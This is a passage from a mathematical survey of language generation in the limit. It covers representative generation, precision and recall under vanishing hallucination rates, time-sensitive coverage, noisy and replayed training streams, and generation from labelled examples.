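In a strip, only tall boxes can contain arbitrarily many strings, so a generator can guarantee 1/2 on all the strips by always choosing the point above. On the full grid, both directions matter, and the best guarantee is 1/4. If one generator guarantees x on the grid and y on every strip, then x + y ≤ 1/2. For example, a generator that guarantees 0.4 on every strip can guarantee at most 0.1 on the grid. The generator cannot postpone choosing how to balance the two guarantees, because an adversary enumerating the grid can make the examples fit wider and wider strips.

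### Representing groups in proportion

Boxes describe regions by position. Peale, Raman and Reingold (2025), in *Representative Language Generation*, instead start from a given list of groups, such as species in a set of animal pictures or viewpoints in a set of essays. At each step their generator outputs a probability distribution over strings. It is α-representative if, at every step and for every group A,

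| Pr[output is in A] − share of the distinct examples so far that are in A | ≤ α.

If a third of the examples are cats and α = 0.05, the generator must put between about 28 and 38 percent of its probability on cats. It must also be eventually valid. A collection allows representative generation in the limit if, for every α > 0, some generator meets both conditions.

The generator must match the proportions from the start, but its output need not be valid until later. Peale and colleagues justify this by pointing out that a generator can check the proportions at each step but can't always check validity. Matching the proportions alone is trivial, since the generator could repeat the examples, but matching them with new strings is difficult.

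Suppose the generator must produce unseen strings that belong to every remaining candidate, and some group has no such strings left. The generator must then give that group's share of the probability to other groups, but no group's share can rise or fall by more than α. With three groups and α = 0.1, this is possible if the exhausted group makes up 8 percent of the examples, but not if it makes up 15 percent. If two groups are exhausted and each makes up 8 percent, the third would have to take 16 percent extra, which is too much. The group closure dimension is the largest number of distinct examples for which this kind of failure can occur. When the groups don't overlap, a uniform bound on the number of examples exists exactly when this dimension is finite for every α.

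Two groups can be enough to remove a uniform bound. The earlier collection of O and all the Eₘ has no uniform bound. If we add all integers up to 0 to every language, the new collection has one, because a generator can output an unseen negative integer from the first step. But if the two groups are the positive integers and the integers up to 0, and all examples so far are positive, then most of the probability must go to positive integers, and the original problem returns.

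Peale and colleagues prove that representative generation is possible for any countable collection and finitely many groups that don't overlap, with a waiting time that depends only on K and α. With infinitely many groups it can fail even if K is known. Let K be the positive integers, with groups {1}, {2, 3}, {4, …, 7}, {8, …, 15} and so on, and let α = 1/2. After the examples 1 to 15, the last group makes up 8/15 of them, or 53 percent, so it must receive at least 3 percent of the probability. But all its members have already appeared, so the generator must either repeat one or give the group too little probability. The same thing happens at the end of every group.

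Peale and colleagues therefore assume that only finitely many strings of K belong to groups with finitely many members in K. Their generator works like Kleinberg and Mullainathan's but uses the last critical language whose unseen strings can match the proportions. K eventually qualifies. Suppose ten strings of K belong to finite groups and α = 0.05. Once 400 distinct examples have appeared, these ten make up at most 2.5 percent of them, and the generator can leave them out.

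They also state the theorem for overlapping groups, with a condition on the groups' intersections, but that version is false. Let K be the positive integers and the groups be the threshold sets {i, i+1, i+2, …}. Every intersection of these groups is infinite or empty, so the condition holds. After the examples 1 to n, the group {n+1, n+2, …} contains none of the examples but every unseen string in K. Its share of a valid generator's output is therefore 100 percent, while its share of the examples is zero. The proof replaces an example with an unseen string from all the same groups, and overlooks that the new string may belong to other groups too. The proof works if the condition instead applies to each set of strings that belong to exactly the same groups, which makes no difference when the groups don't overlap.

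A generator that must provide representation also loses the ability to work by membership queries. Kleinberg and Mullainathan's algorithm can always finish its search for an unseen string, but a search for an unseen string of K in a particular group may never end. Peale and colleagues show that for α below 1/2, no deterministic procedure that computes such distributions from finitely many queries per step can succeed on every choice of one language and two groups.

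The adversary decides K and the groups while the procedure runs. At least every other example is a new string from group 1. Whenever the procedure asks about a new string, the adversary puts it in K and in group 2, and later shows it as an example. If the procedure gives positive probability to a string that it has not asked about and that has not appeared, the adversary leaves that string out of K. The procedure can therefore produce valid strings only from group 2, although at least half of the examples belong to group 1.

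### Where the measures disagree

Kalavasis and colleagues describe density and representation as finer-grained measures of breadth than their own. A generator can do well on one and badly on the other. Let K be the positive integers, known in advance, with the even and the odd numbers as groups. Pair 1 with 2, 3 with 4, and so on. A generator that replies to each number with its partner has lower Banach density 1/2, the best possible. But if the adversary starts with a thousand odd numbers, the generator replies with a thousand even ones, and at each of these steps its proportions of even and odd numbers are as wrong as they can be.

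Now suppose the examples are balanced, and a generator chooses with equal probability between the next unseen power of 2 and the next unseen power of 3. It represents both groups perfectly, but its density is 0 by either measure. Representation doesn't require a generator to cover any particular part of a group.

It also allows a generator to ignore a group whose share of the examples is below α. In the example at the start of the section, suppose the numbers in the emptied stretches form one group. If the examples arrive in the order 1, 2, 3, …, this group's share tends to zero, so a generator that omits it eventually meets any tolerance. The same omission reduces lower Banach density to 0, but omitting a group whose share of long runs tends to zero, such as the square numbers, would not change that density.

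Peale and colleagues suggest giving a representative generator examples chosen to reflect a desired balance of opinions. The generator would reproduce that balance, but it would reproduce a skewed one just as closely. If 90 percent of the examples so far come from one of two groups, a generator that gives each group half of its probability fails the test for any α below 0.4, even if K contains equally many strings of both.

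## Allowing occasional invalid strings in exchange for coverage

With a few exceptions, such as unambiguous generation, the goals described so far require a generator to stop producing invalid strings after finitely many steps. Several papers from 2026 instead allow errors to continue forever at a low rate. The examples given to the generator are still all valid.

Suppose a generator outputs an invalid string at steps 2, 4, 8, 16 and so on, and a valid one at all other steps. It makes 19 errors in the first million steps and 29 in the first billion. It never stops making errors, but their share of its outputs tends to zero, so it has a vanishing hallucination rate. The question is how much coverage it can gain by making these errors.

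### Precision, recall and tail precision

Strauss, Butoi and Cotterell (2026), in *Generating in the Limit with Infinitely Many Hallucinations*, score generators with two standard measures. For a search engine, precision is the share of the returned documents that are relevant, and recall is the share of all relevant documents that the engine returns. K and the generator's outputs are both infinite, so the definitions use limits:

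- **Precision** is the lower limit, as n grows, of the share of the first n outputs that belong to K.
- **Recall** is the lower density of the outputs in K, as defined earlier.
- **Tail precision** is the lower limit of the share of valid strings among the outputs of step n alone.

A generator that outputs one string per step has tail precision 1 if its errors eventually stop and 0 if they don't. If it errs only at steps that are powers of two, its tail precision is 0 even though its precision is 1.

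Eventually valid generators are the special case in which tail precision reaches 1 at some finite step and stays there. If the number of outputs per step can grow, tail precision can also approach 1 without ever reaching it. For example, a generator that outputs n strings at step n, exactly one of them invalid, has a tail precision of 1 in the limit but errs at every step.

The table gives the recall a generator can guarantee with precision 1, according to Strauss and colleagues. The adversary may show only part of K, and the strings it shows have lower density α and upper density β in K.

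| Outputs that may repeat earlier strings | Examples | Recall if errors must stop | Recall if errors need only become rare |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | All of K | 1/2 | 1/2 |
| None | Part of K | α/2 | the larger of 1 − β and α/3 |
| Any fixed share above zero | All of K | 1 | 1 |
| Any fixed share above zero | Part of K | α | 1 |

In the first row, errors gain nothing, because the adversary can still claim half of K by taking turns.

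Allowing occasional errors helps when the adversary withholds some strings forever. At most steps, the generator follows Kleinberg and Wei's eventually valid method. At rare scheduled steps, such as the powers of two, it goes through a fixed list of all possible strings and outputs the next one that neither side has used. The generator eventually outputs every string of K that the adversary withholds, so recall is at least 1 − β.

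Exploration improves the guarantee only if the adversary shows less than two thirds of K. If the adversary shows exactly a fifth of K, exploration raises the guarantee from 10 percent to 80 percent. If it shows nine tenths, exploration lowers the guarantee from 45 percent to 30 percent. The bound in the second case is α/3 instead of α/2 because the proof allows for the adversary showing two strings between ordinary outputs.

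If the generator may repeat strings even 0.1 percent of the time, it can also explore strings that the adversary has already shown, and recall rises to 1. Recall counts a string however late it appears, so coverage can still be very slow. If the generator explores only at steps that are powers of two, it reaches the hundredth string on its list at about step 10³⁰.

### Coverage with deadlines

Ganju, McVoy and colleagues (2026), in *A Theory of Time-Sensitive Language Generation*, count a string only if the generator produces it in time. They treat the order of the strings as a ranking by preference, for example with short programs or simple proofs first. A deadline function D gives the generator until step D(i) to output kᵢ, the i-th string of K. Their measure is

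timely lower density = lim inf (as n → ∞) of |{i ≤ n : the generator outputs kᵢ by step D(i)}| / n.

This is ordinary lower density when there are no deadlines, and an eventually valid generator can then guarantee one half. Ganju and colleagues prove that for any deadlines, however late, there are collections on which no eventually valid generator can guarantee more than zero.

One such collection divides the positive integers into the blocks {1}, {2, 3}, {4, …, 7}, {8, …, 15} and so on. For each j, the language Bⱼ contains blocks 0 to j in full and only the first number of every later block. For example, B₃ consists of 1 to 15 and the numbers 16, 32, 64, …. The collection also includes the set of all positive integers.

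Suppose K is the set of all positive integers, and the adversary begins by showing only numbers from B₃. If this continues, an eventually valid generator must output only finitely many numbers outside B₃, because K might be B₃. Say it outputs 500 of them. B₃ contains only 31 of the first million integers, so the generator can output at most 531 of that million while the adversary stays inside B₃. The adversary waits until the deadlines for all million have passed, then fills in some missing numbers and repeats this with B_j for a larger j and a longer range. The share of K that the generator outputs on time falls towards zero. Without deadlines, the generator could recover by outputting the missing numbers later.

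#### How many errors the deadlines require

By step t, the deadlines of about D⁻¹(t) strings have passed, where D⁻¹ is the inverse of D. In the example, almost all of these strings lie outside Bⱼ, so a generator that covers a fixed share of them must output many strings that would be invalid if K were Bⱼ. Ganju and colleagues prove that a generator has zero timely lower density on such collections if its hallucination rate becomes negligible compared with D⁻¹(t)/t.

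If the i-th deadline is D(i) = i², about 1,000 deadlines have passed by step one million, so the necessary error rate is on the order of 0.1 percent, and it shrinks as t grows. If D(i) = 10i, one deadline passes every ten steps, so the necessary rate never shrinks. Timely coverage is therefore possible with a vanishing hallucination rate only if the deadlines grow faster than linearly.

For every such D, Ganju and colleagues construct a generator with a timely lower density of one half. Its hallucination rate can follow any vanishing schedule that shrinks more slowly than D⁻¹(t)/t.

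1. At most steps, it follows an eventually valid generator that has lower density one half.
2. At rare random steps, it speculates. It picks one of the first C candidates at random and outputs the first unclaimed string of that language.
3. C grows slowly, so K is eventually one of the candidates it can pick. Between one deadline and the next, the generator speculates about 10C times, so it draws from K about ten times.

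For large i, the generator has almost certainly speculated from K at least i times by step D(i). Each speculation outputs the first string of K that neither the adversary nor the generator has output yet, so by then the two have together output all of the first i strings. The speculations are too rare to affect the underlying generator much, and the combined method still covers half of K.

If D(i) = i² and C grows like log₂ i, the generator speculates at about 8 percent of the first million steps and about 0.02 percent of the first trillion.

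Ganju and colleagues call coverage of one half optimal, but that limit applies to deterministic generators. Their generator makes random choices, and its input stream is fixed in advance. Without deadlines, the best coverage in that setting is about 63 percent, so the limit with deadlines may also be above one half.

Tight deadlines also delay the start of useful speculation. If D(i) = i^(1+a) and K is the s-th candidate on the list, the generator begins to speculate from K at roughly step s^(1/a). For the thousandth candidate, this is about step 1,000 if a = 1 and 10³⁰ if a = 0.1. The exponents 1 + a and 1/a are equal when a ≈ 0.618, where both are the golden ratio, about 1.618. Ganju and colleagues conjecture that this number governs the best possible tradeoff.

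Eventually valid generators can still meet deadlines some of the time. Even with D(i) = i, one such generator has a timely upper density of one half.

### Correct but worthless statements

*Flood and Harvest* mainly studies a program that writes mathematical statements and sends them to a proof checker, which accepts every correct proof, however pointless the result. One example in the paper is a machine-checked identity that involves the golden ratio, the gamma function and the zeta function but amounts to 1 + 1 = 2.

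The model has two languages: a formal language F, which contains every statement the checker would accept, and a valuable language K inside F. The generator has to learn about K from examples, which represent the published literature and cover only a share α of K. An output outside F is a hallucination, an output in F but not in K is trivial, and an unseen output in K is valuable.

The checker lets the generator avoid hallucinations by testing each statement before outputting it. The generator can cover all of K without asserting anything false by outputting all of F. For some collections, no generator can do this without the checker. But if two candidates for K lie in the same F, the checker gives the same answers for both, so exact breadth still requires Angluin's condition among the candidates that share a formal language.

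A small example shows why trivial statements are necessary. Let F be the nonnegative integers, and let K be either all even numbers or the smaller set {2, 6, 10, …}. The adversary shows only numbers from the smaller set, so both candidates always fit the numbers shown.

- If K is the smaller set, every multiple of 4 is trivial. A generator that allows itself only finitely many trivial outputs must eventually stop outputting multiples of 4.
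- If K is the set of all even numbers, the examples can be exactly the same, so the generator stops there too. It misses nearly all the multiples of 4, and the adversary can claim half of the remaining even numbers. This leaves the generator with a quarter of K.
- If the generator instead outputs a new multiple of 4 at steps 1, 4, 9, 16 and so on, it eventually outputs all of them. It then covers three quarters of the even numbers. If K is the smaller set, it outputs about √n trivial numbers in n steps, so their share tends to zero.

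In the general version, where the smaller set has density α in the larger one, the best possible coverage of the larger set is α/2 with finitely many trivial outputs and 1 − α/2 with infinitely many. If the literature records a fifth of the valuable statements, the best possible coverage is 10 percent and 90 percent respectively. It matters only whether the total number of trivial outputs is finite or infinite, not how often they occur, because any schedule that never ends, however sparse, eventually reaches every missing statement.

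The sharp jump holds for this specially constructed pair of candidates. For an arbitrary countable collection, the generator guarantees 1 − β, like the exploration method of Strauss and colleagues, but the checker ensures that its infinitely many errors are trivial instead of false. The model represents the valuable statements as an unknown set and does not define what makes a statement valuable. Deleting the trivial statements afterwards would require judging which ones are valuable, which the checker cannot do.

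### Collections that force errors

Kleinberg and Mullainathan's algorithm eventually generates only valid strings for any countable list of candidate languages, so no countable list requires continued errors. *Hallucination Rates in Language Generation* (Panigrahi, Wei and Zhang, 2026) shows that for some uncountable collections, a generator can make its error rate approach zero but cannot eventually stop making errors.

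Suppose an infinite tree has two children at every node. The root holds one string, each of its children holds two, each of their children holds three, and so on, with no string appearing at more than one node. Each infinite path down from the root defines a language made up of all the strings along it. Once the adversary shows one of a node's strings, all of that node's strings must be valid, so the generator can output another one. The generator has to guess only after the adversary has shown all of a node's strings, and the adversary can then move to a child that makes the guess wrong. The adversary can force infinitely many errors this way, but it needs at least 1 + 2 + … + 100 = 5,050 steps to force 100 of them.

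For every β above 0 and up to 1, Panigrahi and colleagues construct a collection whose lowest achievable error rate is exactly β. If K can be any infinite set of positive integers, the adversary can make every output wrong by always showing a number larger than any shown or generated so far.

Accepting errors does not always improve coverage. Panigrahi and colleagues give an uncountable collection that a generator can handle with finitely many errors, but on which no generator can guarantee an upper density above zero, however many errors it makes.

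### How serious the concession is

Eventual validity still allows a billion errors at the start, whereas the generator that errs at powers of two would need 2 to the power of a billion steps to make that many. *Mistake-Bounded Language Generation* (2026) proposes a stricter standard than eventual validity or the standard that generator meets. It limits the total number of mistakes, and the limit may depend on K but not on the order of the examples.

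A low rate of errors per step can also be misleading because, as Panigrahi and colleagues point out, a generator may repeat valid strings more often than invalid ones. For example, if the adversary withholds a valid string for 10,000 steps, the generator could output that string in 99 of every 100 steps and a new invalid string in the other. Only 1% of its steps would be errors, but 100 of its 101 distinct outputs would be invalid. Forbidding repeats prevents this.

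*PAC Learning to Sample* (2026) instead defines the hallucination rate of a finished model as the probability that a random output lies outside the true language. A model with a rate of 0.1 percent would produce about a thousand invalid outputs per million for as long as people used it. The vanishing rates above describe a generator that keeps running and explores less and less often.

The average also does not show how unreliable the exploratory outputs are. Almost all strings of letters are nonsense, so a generator that explores a list of all strings would produce mostly nonsense at those steps. With deadlines, the number of errors is comparable to the number of strings whose deadlines have passed. If 1,000 deadlines have passed after a million steps, a few hundred errors are a tiny share of all outputs but a large number compared with the strings produced on time. Most of the other outputs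 are strings that were not yet due.

Ganju and colleagues, Strauss and colleagues, and *Flood and Harvest* all describe generators that can identify their exploratory outputs and could therefore label them as guesses. After some finite time, every error would carry this label. A reader could then rely on the unlabelled outputs, although nobody could tell when that time had come.

Nobody could tell which of the labelled guesses were wrong, either. *Flood and Harvest* works through the first 20 steps of its even-number example, in which the generator explores by outputting 0, 4, 8 and 12. If K is the set of all even numbers, these guesses add coverage and all 20 outputs are correct, but if K is the smaller set, the guesses are wrong. The examples are the same in both cases and always would be. Discarding every guess would remove the errors, but also the extra coverage.

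## Streams with errors, omissions and the generator's own output

Except for those on streams that show only part of K, all results so far assume perfect examples. Real models' training data contains false statements and broken code, leaves out most valid sentences, and increasingly includes text that models wrote. The harm from these defects depends on the collection of candidate languages and the guarantee the generator must meet.

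### Finitely many wrong strings

Raman and Raman (2025) proposed a model in which a noisy enumeration contains every string of K and finitely many strings from outside K. The generator doesn't know which strings are wrong or how many. *Language Generation in the Limit: Noise, Loss, and Feedback* (Bai, Panigrahi and Zhang, 2026) also studies streams of noise level i, which contain at most i wrong strings.

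One wrong string can make Kleinberg and Mullainathan's algorithm fail permanently. Suppose K = L₃ in the threshold family and −50 appears in the stream. This rules out L₃ and leaves only ℤ and the thresholds L₋₅₀, L₋₅₁ and so on as candidates. All of them contain 0, the first string in the usual order, so the algorithm outputs 0 forever, although 0 is not in K.

For countable collections, Raman and Raman's method avoids this problem by using only the second half of the examples seen so far. If the last wrong string appears at step 1,000, that half is free of errors after step 2,000. A non-uniform generator can then use that half as its input, because such generators don't need to see all of K.

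Mehrotra, Velegkas and colleagues (2026), in *Language Generation with Infinite Contamination*, found a method that needs only membership queries. They extend the list of candidates with every language that can be made from a candidate by adding finitely many strings and removing finitely many others. The longer list is still countable, and it includes L₃ ∪ {−50}, which the stream above enumerates perfectly. Run on this list, Kleinberg and Mullainathan's algorithm therefore eventually outputs only unseen strings from L₃ ∪ {−50}. Since −50 has already appeared, those strings belong to L₃.

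The same method preserves density over the whole run, so the guaranteed density of one half for every countable collection still holds with any finite number of errors and omissions. Two other kinds of output are less robust to these changes.

- **Naming a language.** Let the candidates be ℕ∖{1} and ℕ∖{2}, and let the stream enumerate ℕ. The stream contains exactly one wrong string whichever candidate is K, and neither candidate is a subset of the other. A generator that has to name a candidate inside K therefore fails for one of them, while a generator that outputs strings can use 3, 4, 5 and so on.
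- **Covering K at every late step.** Let the candidates be ℕ and the set of primes. The adversary shows primes until the output set contains only primes, then shows one other number, and repeats. Each stage must end, because otherwise K could be the primes with finitely many errors. The finished stream enumerates ℕ, but at the end of every stage the output set has density zero in ℕ. Without errors, a learner could easily identify K in this collection.

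### A collection that one wrong string ruins

Raman and Raman left open whether every collection that allows generation from clean examples also allows it from noisy ones. Bai and colleagues showed that some uncountable collections do not. In their example, every language is a set of integers of one of two types:

- **Upward languages** contain 0 and every integer from some point upward.
- **Downward languages** lack 0 and contain every negative integer.

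Each remaining integer may or may not be in the language. With clean examples, a generator outputs an integer smaller than every example so far until 0 appears. After that, it outputs integers larger than every example, every earlier output and the current step number. If K is a downward language, 0 never appears and every output is valid. If K is an upward language, 0 eventually appears, and the outputs eventually pass the point from which K contains every integer.

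If the stream may contain one wrong string, the adversary can show 0 and then use the same stages as in the earlier example of two collections whose union has no generator. In each stage, it shows positive integers in increasing order until the generator outputs one larger than any shown so far. It never shows that integer, but shows the next negative integer and then continues upward from above the skipped one.

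Every stage ends, because otherwise the stream would be a clean enumeration of an upward language whose only unseen strings are larger than all the examples, and the generator would fail on it. The finished stream consists of 0, all the negative integers and some positive ones. Removing 0 leaves a downward language, so K can be that language and 0 the single wrong string. The generator has then output infinitely many invalid integers.

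Omitting one string has the same effect. If the adversary runs the same stages but never shows 0, the stream could be either a complete enumeration of a downward language or an enumeration of an upward language that omits only 0.

Bai and colleagues extend the example by replacing 0 with the numbers 0, 1, …, i, which a language must either contain in full or lack entirely. A generator can then tolerate i wrong strings by switching to large integers only when all i + 1 numbers have appeared, but no generator can tolerate i + 1 wrong strings. So each additional error makes generation impossible for some collection. For some collections, there is a successful generator for each fixed number of wrong strings, but no single generator works when the number is finite and unknown.

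### When the number of errors does not matter

Aaron Li and Ian Zhang (2026), in *Characterizing the Effect of Noise in Language Generation in the Limit*, found a different pattern for uniform and non-uniform generation, where the waiting time cannot depend on the order of the examples. (They are not the Li and Zhang who wrote GenLimitLib.) A single wrong string again makes some collections impossible to generate from. But any collection that allows uniform generation with one wrong string also allows it with any fixed number of them. The same holds for non-uniform generation.

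One wrong string can remove a uniform bound on the number of examples a generator needs. For each n, the construction uses n strings s₁, …, sₙ and n infinite sets R₁, …, Rₙ, with no overlap between any of them. For each index x from 1 to n, one language contains every sᵧ and every Rᵧ except sₓ and Rₓ. If the examples have no errors, one is enough, because seeing sᵧ or a member of Rᵧ shows that all of Rᵧ is valid. If one example may be wrong, the adversary can show s₁, …, sₙ. Any of these strings might be the error, so none of the sets is guaranteed to be valid. This can happen for every n, so no fixed number of examples is enough.

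In uniform generation, errors beyond the first do no additional harm. To see why, suppose ten examples always suffice when at most one is wrong, and the stream now contains up to five wrong strings.

1. Split 1,000 examples into 100 blocks of ten. At most two blocks can contain two or more wrong strings.
2. Generate a new string from each block. At most two of these 100 strings are invalid.
3. Split the 100 strings into ten blocks of ten. At most one block contains two invalid strings, so at most one of the ten strings generated from these blocks is invalid.
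4. Use these ten strings as examples. By assumption, they are enough to generate valid strings.

Each round at least halves the number of errors. The argument doesn't work for a generator that tolerates no errors, since five wrong strings could then spoil five different blocks.

### Infinitely many wrong strings

If the adversary can insert wrong strings forever, their frequency matters. The noise rate at step n is the share of the first n examples that lie outside K, assuming that no example repeats. Mehrotra and colleagues proved that valid generation is possible for every countable collection if the noise rate tends to zero, even if the adversary also withholds infinitely many strings of K. Wrong strings at steps 2, 4, 8, 16 and so on therefore don't prevent valid generation in the long run.

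Their generator cannot eliminate a candidate because of a few mismatches, so it ranks candidates instead.

1. The i-th candidate has a tolerance of 1/2ⁱ⁺¹, which is 1/4 for the first, 1/8 for the second and so on.
2. A candidate's score is its position on the list plus the step since which its noise rate has stayed within its tolerance. Each new violation makes the score worse.
3. The generator intersects candidates in order of score, stopping before the intersection would become finite, and outputs an unseen string from the result.

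If K is the target, its noise rate eventually stays within its tolerance, so its score stops changing. Only finitely many candidates can permanently rank ahead of it, and they also stay within their tolerances. The tolerances add up to at most 1/2, so at least half of the examples belong to both K and all of these candidates. Their intersection is therefore infinite, so the generator includes K in the intersection and its output is valid.

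A noise rate that stays above zero can make generation impossible, even for a finite collection. Suppose there are 100 candidate sets, where Nᵢ contains the positive integers that do not leave remainder i when divided by 100. If the adversary shows 1, 2, 3, …, about 1 percent of the examples are wrong for each candidate. No integer belongs to all 100 sets, so every output is invalid for at least one of them, and the generator is wrong infinitely often for some candidate. Mehrotra and colleagues give a similar example with the numbers that do leave remainder i, but 99 percent of that stream would be wrong, so the low rate they state requires the sets used here.

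Generation at a fixed noise rate c is possible exactly when any finite group of candidate languages has infinitely many strings in common if a single stream could stay within rate c for all of them. A collection with fewer than 1/c languages always meets this condition. For example, with nine candidates and 10 percent noise, at least a tenth of the examples are valid for all nine.

### Why density tolerates less

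Positive density is possible for every countable collection only if the total amount of contamination is finite. In the ℕ and primes example, the adversary can show the smallest unseen non-prime at steps 2, 4, 8, 16 and so on, and the next prime at all other steps. Every positive integer eventually appears, so this is a perfect enumeration of ℕ, but it is also an enumeration of the primes with a noise rate that tends to zero. A generator that is eventually valid in both cases must therefore eventually output only primes, which have density zero in ℕ.

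If K = ℕ, the stream in this example gets further and further ahead of the numbers it has yet to show, because the n-th prime is roughly n ln n. Mehrotra and colleagues therefore consider an M-bounded adversary. From some step on, any example from K that it shows at step n must be among the first Mn strings of K. Against this adversary, with a vanishing noise rate and arbitrary omissions, a generator can guarantee a lower density as close as desired to 1/(2M) over its whole run. For M = 2, this is nearly 25 percent.

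If the ranking puts easier strings first, the restriction resembles curriculum learning, in which a model trains on easy examples before hard ones. Mehrotra and colleagues suggest that curriculum learning may help real models cope with noisy web data. The theorem supports this only by analogy, because it concerns an adversary who must respect a fixed ranking of K, not how a curriculum affects a neural network.

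### Missing strings and no examples

Omissions alone don't prevent valid generation. Non-uniform generators also work on partial streams, because any finite beginning of a partial stream could also be the beginning of a complete one. Omissions reduce coverage, to α/2 if the strings shown have lower density α. Mehrotra and colleagues describe a generator that does better at some steps by outputting sets. Its set covers at least a share α of K at infinitely many steps, even if the stream contains finitely many wrong strings.

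Kleinberg and Mullainathan's algorithm can fail on partial streams. In the earlier example, it outputs −1 until an odd number appears, so it outputs −1 forever if the adversary shows no odd numbers.

A generator that tolerates omissions may still fail when the stream contains errors. Let K = ℕ be first on the list, followed by the languages {−1, −2} ∪ {1, …, i − 1} ∪ T for i = 1, 2, 3, …, where T contains all integers from −100 downward. If the stream is −2, −1, 1, 2, 3, …, the errors −2 and −1 eliminate K. From the second step on, Charikar and Pabbaraju's intersection algorithm has only one candidate that fits, and that candidate's only unseen strings are in T, so every output is invalid.

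In the extreme case, the adversary shows nothing, and the generator must produce an endless sequence of different strings that eventually all belong to K. This is possible for the threshold family. The sequence 0, 1, 2, 3, … is valid from the start if K = ℤ, and after its first fifty strings if K = L₅₀. The task is impossible for the earlier collection {O, E₃}, because the two languages share only three numbers.

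Bai and colleagues prove that a countable collection allows generation without examples exactly when every finite group of its languages has infinitely many strings in common. At step t, the generator can output a new string that belongs to all of the first t languages. If the waiting time must be the same for every K, infinitely many strings must belong to every language in the collection, which is not true of the threshold languages.

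They also show that this task is equivalent to a strict form of noisy generation, in which the waiting time cannot depend on the number of wrong strings. If a generator had to be correct after 1,000 examples no matter how many of them were wrong, all 1,000 could be wrong, and the generator would have to succeed without any information about K.

### The generator's own output

Published text written by a model can end up in the training data of later models. This can cause model collapse, in which models trained on the output of earlier ones gradually lose the rarer parts of what they learned. Model collapse differs from mode collapse, the failure of a single generator to cover K, which can occur even with perfect training data.

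*Language Generation with Replay* (Racca, Valko and Sanyal, 2026) adds this feedback loop to the game. At each step, the adversary shows either a string of K or one of the generator's earlier outputs. The stream can contain any number of invalid strings, but only ones the generator produced. The paper addresses whether feedback can keep a generator from becoming reliable. Since the model has no coverage requirement, it doesn't address whether the generator loses rare strings.

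Replay does not affect uniform generation. If d distinct examples are enough without replay, the generator can repeat the first example until d distinct examples have appeared. The first example must be valid because there was no earlier output to replay, and repeating it gives the adversary nothing new to replay. All d examples are therefore valid, and so is every output after that.

Non-uniform generation can fail, even on a countable collection, when the stream may replay the generator's own outputs. Let the candidates be the set of positive integers and, for each n, the language Fₙ that contains 1, …, n and every integer up to 0. Suppose a generator needs ten examples when K is the positive integers. The adversary shows 1 to 10, then keeps repeating the generator's latest output. Each output must be a new positive integer, since K might be the positive integers. But the stream is also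 allowed if K = F₁₀, because everything after the first ten examples is a replay. The replays count as distinct examples even though they give the generator no new information, so after finitely many of them the outputs must also belong to F₁₀. The only positive integers in F₁₀ are 1 to 10, which have all appeared, so no valid output is left.

Generation in the limit remains possible under replay for every countable collection, because the adversary must eventually show every string of K. But a string provides no evidence if the generator has already output it. Racca and colleagues handle this difficulty with an algorithm they call Witness Protection.

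1. It treats an example as certainly valid only if the generator had not output it before it appeared.
2. For each pair of candidates that contain all the certain examples, it reserves the first string that belongs to the later candidate but not to the earlier one. It never outputs a reserved string while both candidates remain.
3. It otherwise chooses strings much as Kleinberg and Mullainathan's algorithm does, ignoring its own earlier outputs when it compares candidates.

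When a reserved string appears, it is certainly valid and eliminates the candidate that lacks it. The algorithm needs only membership queries.

For some uncountable collections, a single replayed string is enough to make generation impossible. The construction uses upward and downward languages with an unknown number b in place of 0, and adds markers numbered 1 to b to each language so that the highest marker reveals b. The adversary shows markers until the generator outputs a new one, number z, then shows all the markers up to z. The generator cannot tell whether marker z is valid, so b could be z or z − 1, which lets the adversary use the same staged strategy as before.

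*Language Generation with Replay* compares the methods behind its positive results with data cleaning, watermarking and output filtering. Unlike developers, the generator in the model remembers every string it has ever output. On the web, the output of a developer's model is mixed with other models' text and with edited copies that no longer match the original.

### Naming a language under replay

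Replay is most harmful when the generator has to name a candidate language contained in K, because the adversary can then show any string from any language the generator has named. Racca and colleagues found a collection of four languages for which this makes success impossible. Li and Zhang, working with GenLimitLib, reduced the number to three using the example from the work on bounded memory: T ∪ {a, b}, T ∪ {a, c} and T ∪ {b, c}, where T is infinite.

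The adversary first shows a string from T. Suppose the generator names T ∪ {a, b}. The adversary then enumerates T ∪ {a, b, c}. If K is T ∪ {a, c}, then b is a replay, and if K is T ∪ {b, c}, then a is a replay. The stream is the same in both cases, so the generator must eventually name a language contained in both languages. No candidate fits inside their intersection, T ∪ {c}. The same argument works for any other first guess. Unlimited memory doesn't help, but a generator that outputs strings can succeed by drawing from T.

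Li and Zhang also determined exactly when a deterministic generator can succeed at this task on a finite collection. For every possible first example x, there must be a first guess G with the following property. If the candidates that contain x are grouped by which strings they have outside G, then for each group, some language in the collection is contained in every member.

The groups matter because the adversary can replay anything in G, so only the strings it shows from outside G are certain to be valid. In the three-language example with G = T ∪ {a, b}, the other two candidates each have only c outside G. They form a group, but no candidate is contained in both.

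Every collection of two languages meets the condition, so a counterexample needs at least three. The generator can start by guessing either language. If the other language has strings outside the guess, the two are in different groups, and a string from outside the guess shows which one is K. If the other language is contained in the guess, the generator can safely name that language from then on.

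## Negative examples and feedback

The impossibility results on breadth all depend on candidate languages that are too large. Valid examples cannot rule these out, but examples labelled as invalid can. A learner can identify K from a Gold informant, which is a stream of all strings with correct labels, so a generator that receives such a stream can cover all of K.

### Full coverage from labelled examples

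Suppose the generator eventually receives every string, each labelled as valid or invalid. At each step, it finds the first candidate language on the list that agrees with all the labels so far and outputs every unseen string in that language. This rule identifies K from an informant, so for every countable collection, the generator eventually settles on K and from then on outputs exactly the unseen strings of K.

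The table shows a run with K = L₃, where the list is again ℤ, L₀, L₁, L₋₁, L₂, L₋₂, L₃, ….

| Step | Example | Label | First candidate that agrees | Invalid strings in the output set |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 7 | valid | ℤ | 2, 1, −1 and all other unseen integers below 3 |
| 2 | 0 | invalid | L₁ | 1 and 2 |
| 3 | 5 | valid | L₁ | 1 and 2 |
| 4 | 2 | invalid | L₃ | none |

When K was ℤ, Gold's adversary succeeded by showing only elements of L₀ until the learner guessed L₀. With labels, a stream for L₀ must eventually mark −1 as invalid, which would be false if K were ℤ. The generator can therefore guess ℤ until it sees an invalid example, and if K is ℤ, it is right from the first step.

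For this family, one invalid example is enough, provided that one is sure to arrive whenever K is not ℤ. The generator can guess ℤ until it arrives and then guess Lₘ, where m is the smallest valid example. For the regular languages, no finite number of invalid examples is enough. Suppose the adversary labels a finite set N of strings as invalid and then shows only valid ones. Let C be the language of all strings outside N. C still fits the examples, and every finite subset of C lies in a regular subset of C that omits infinitely many of C's strings. C therefore has no tell-tale, not even a weak one, and the adversary can proceed as if there were no labels.

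### Random labelled examples

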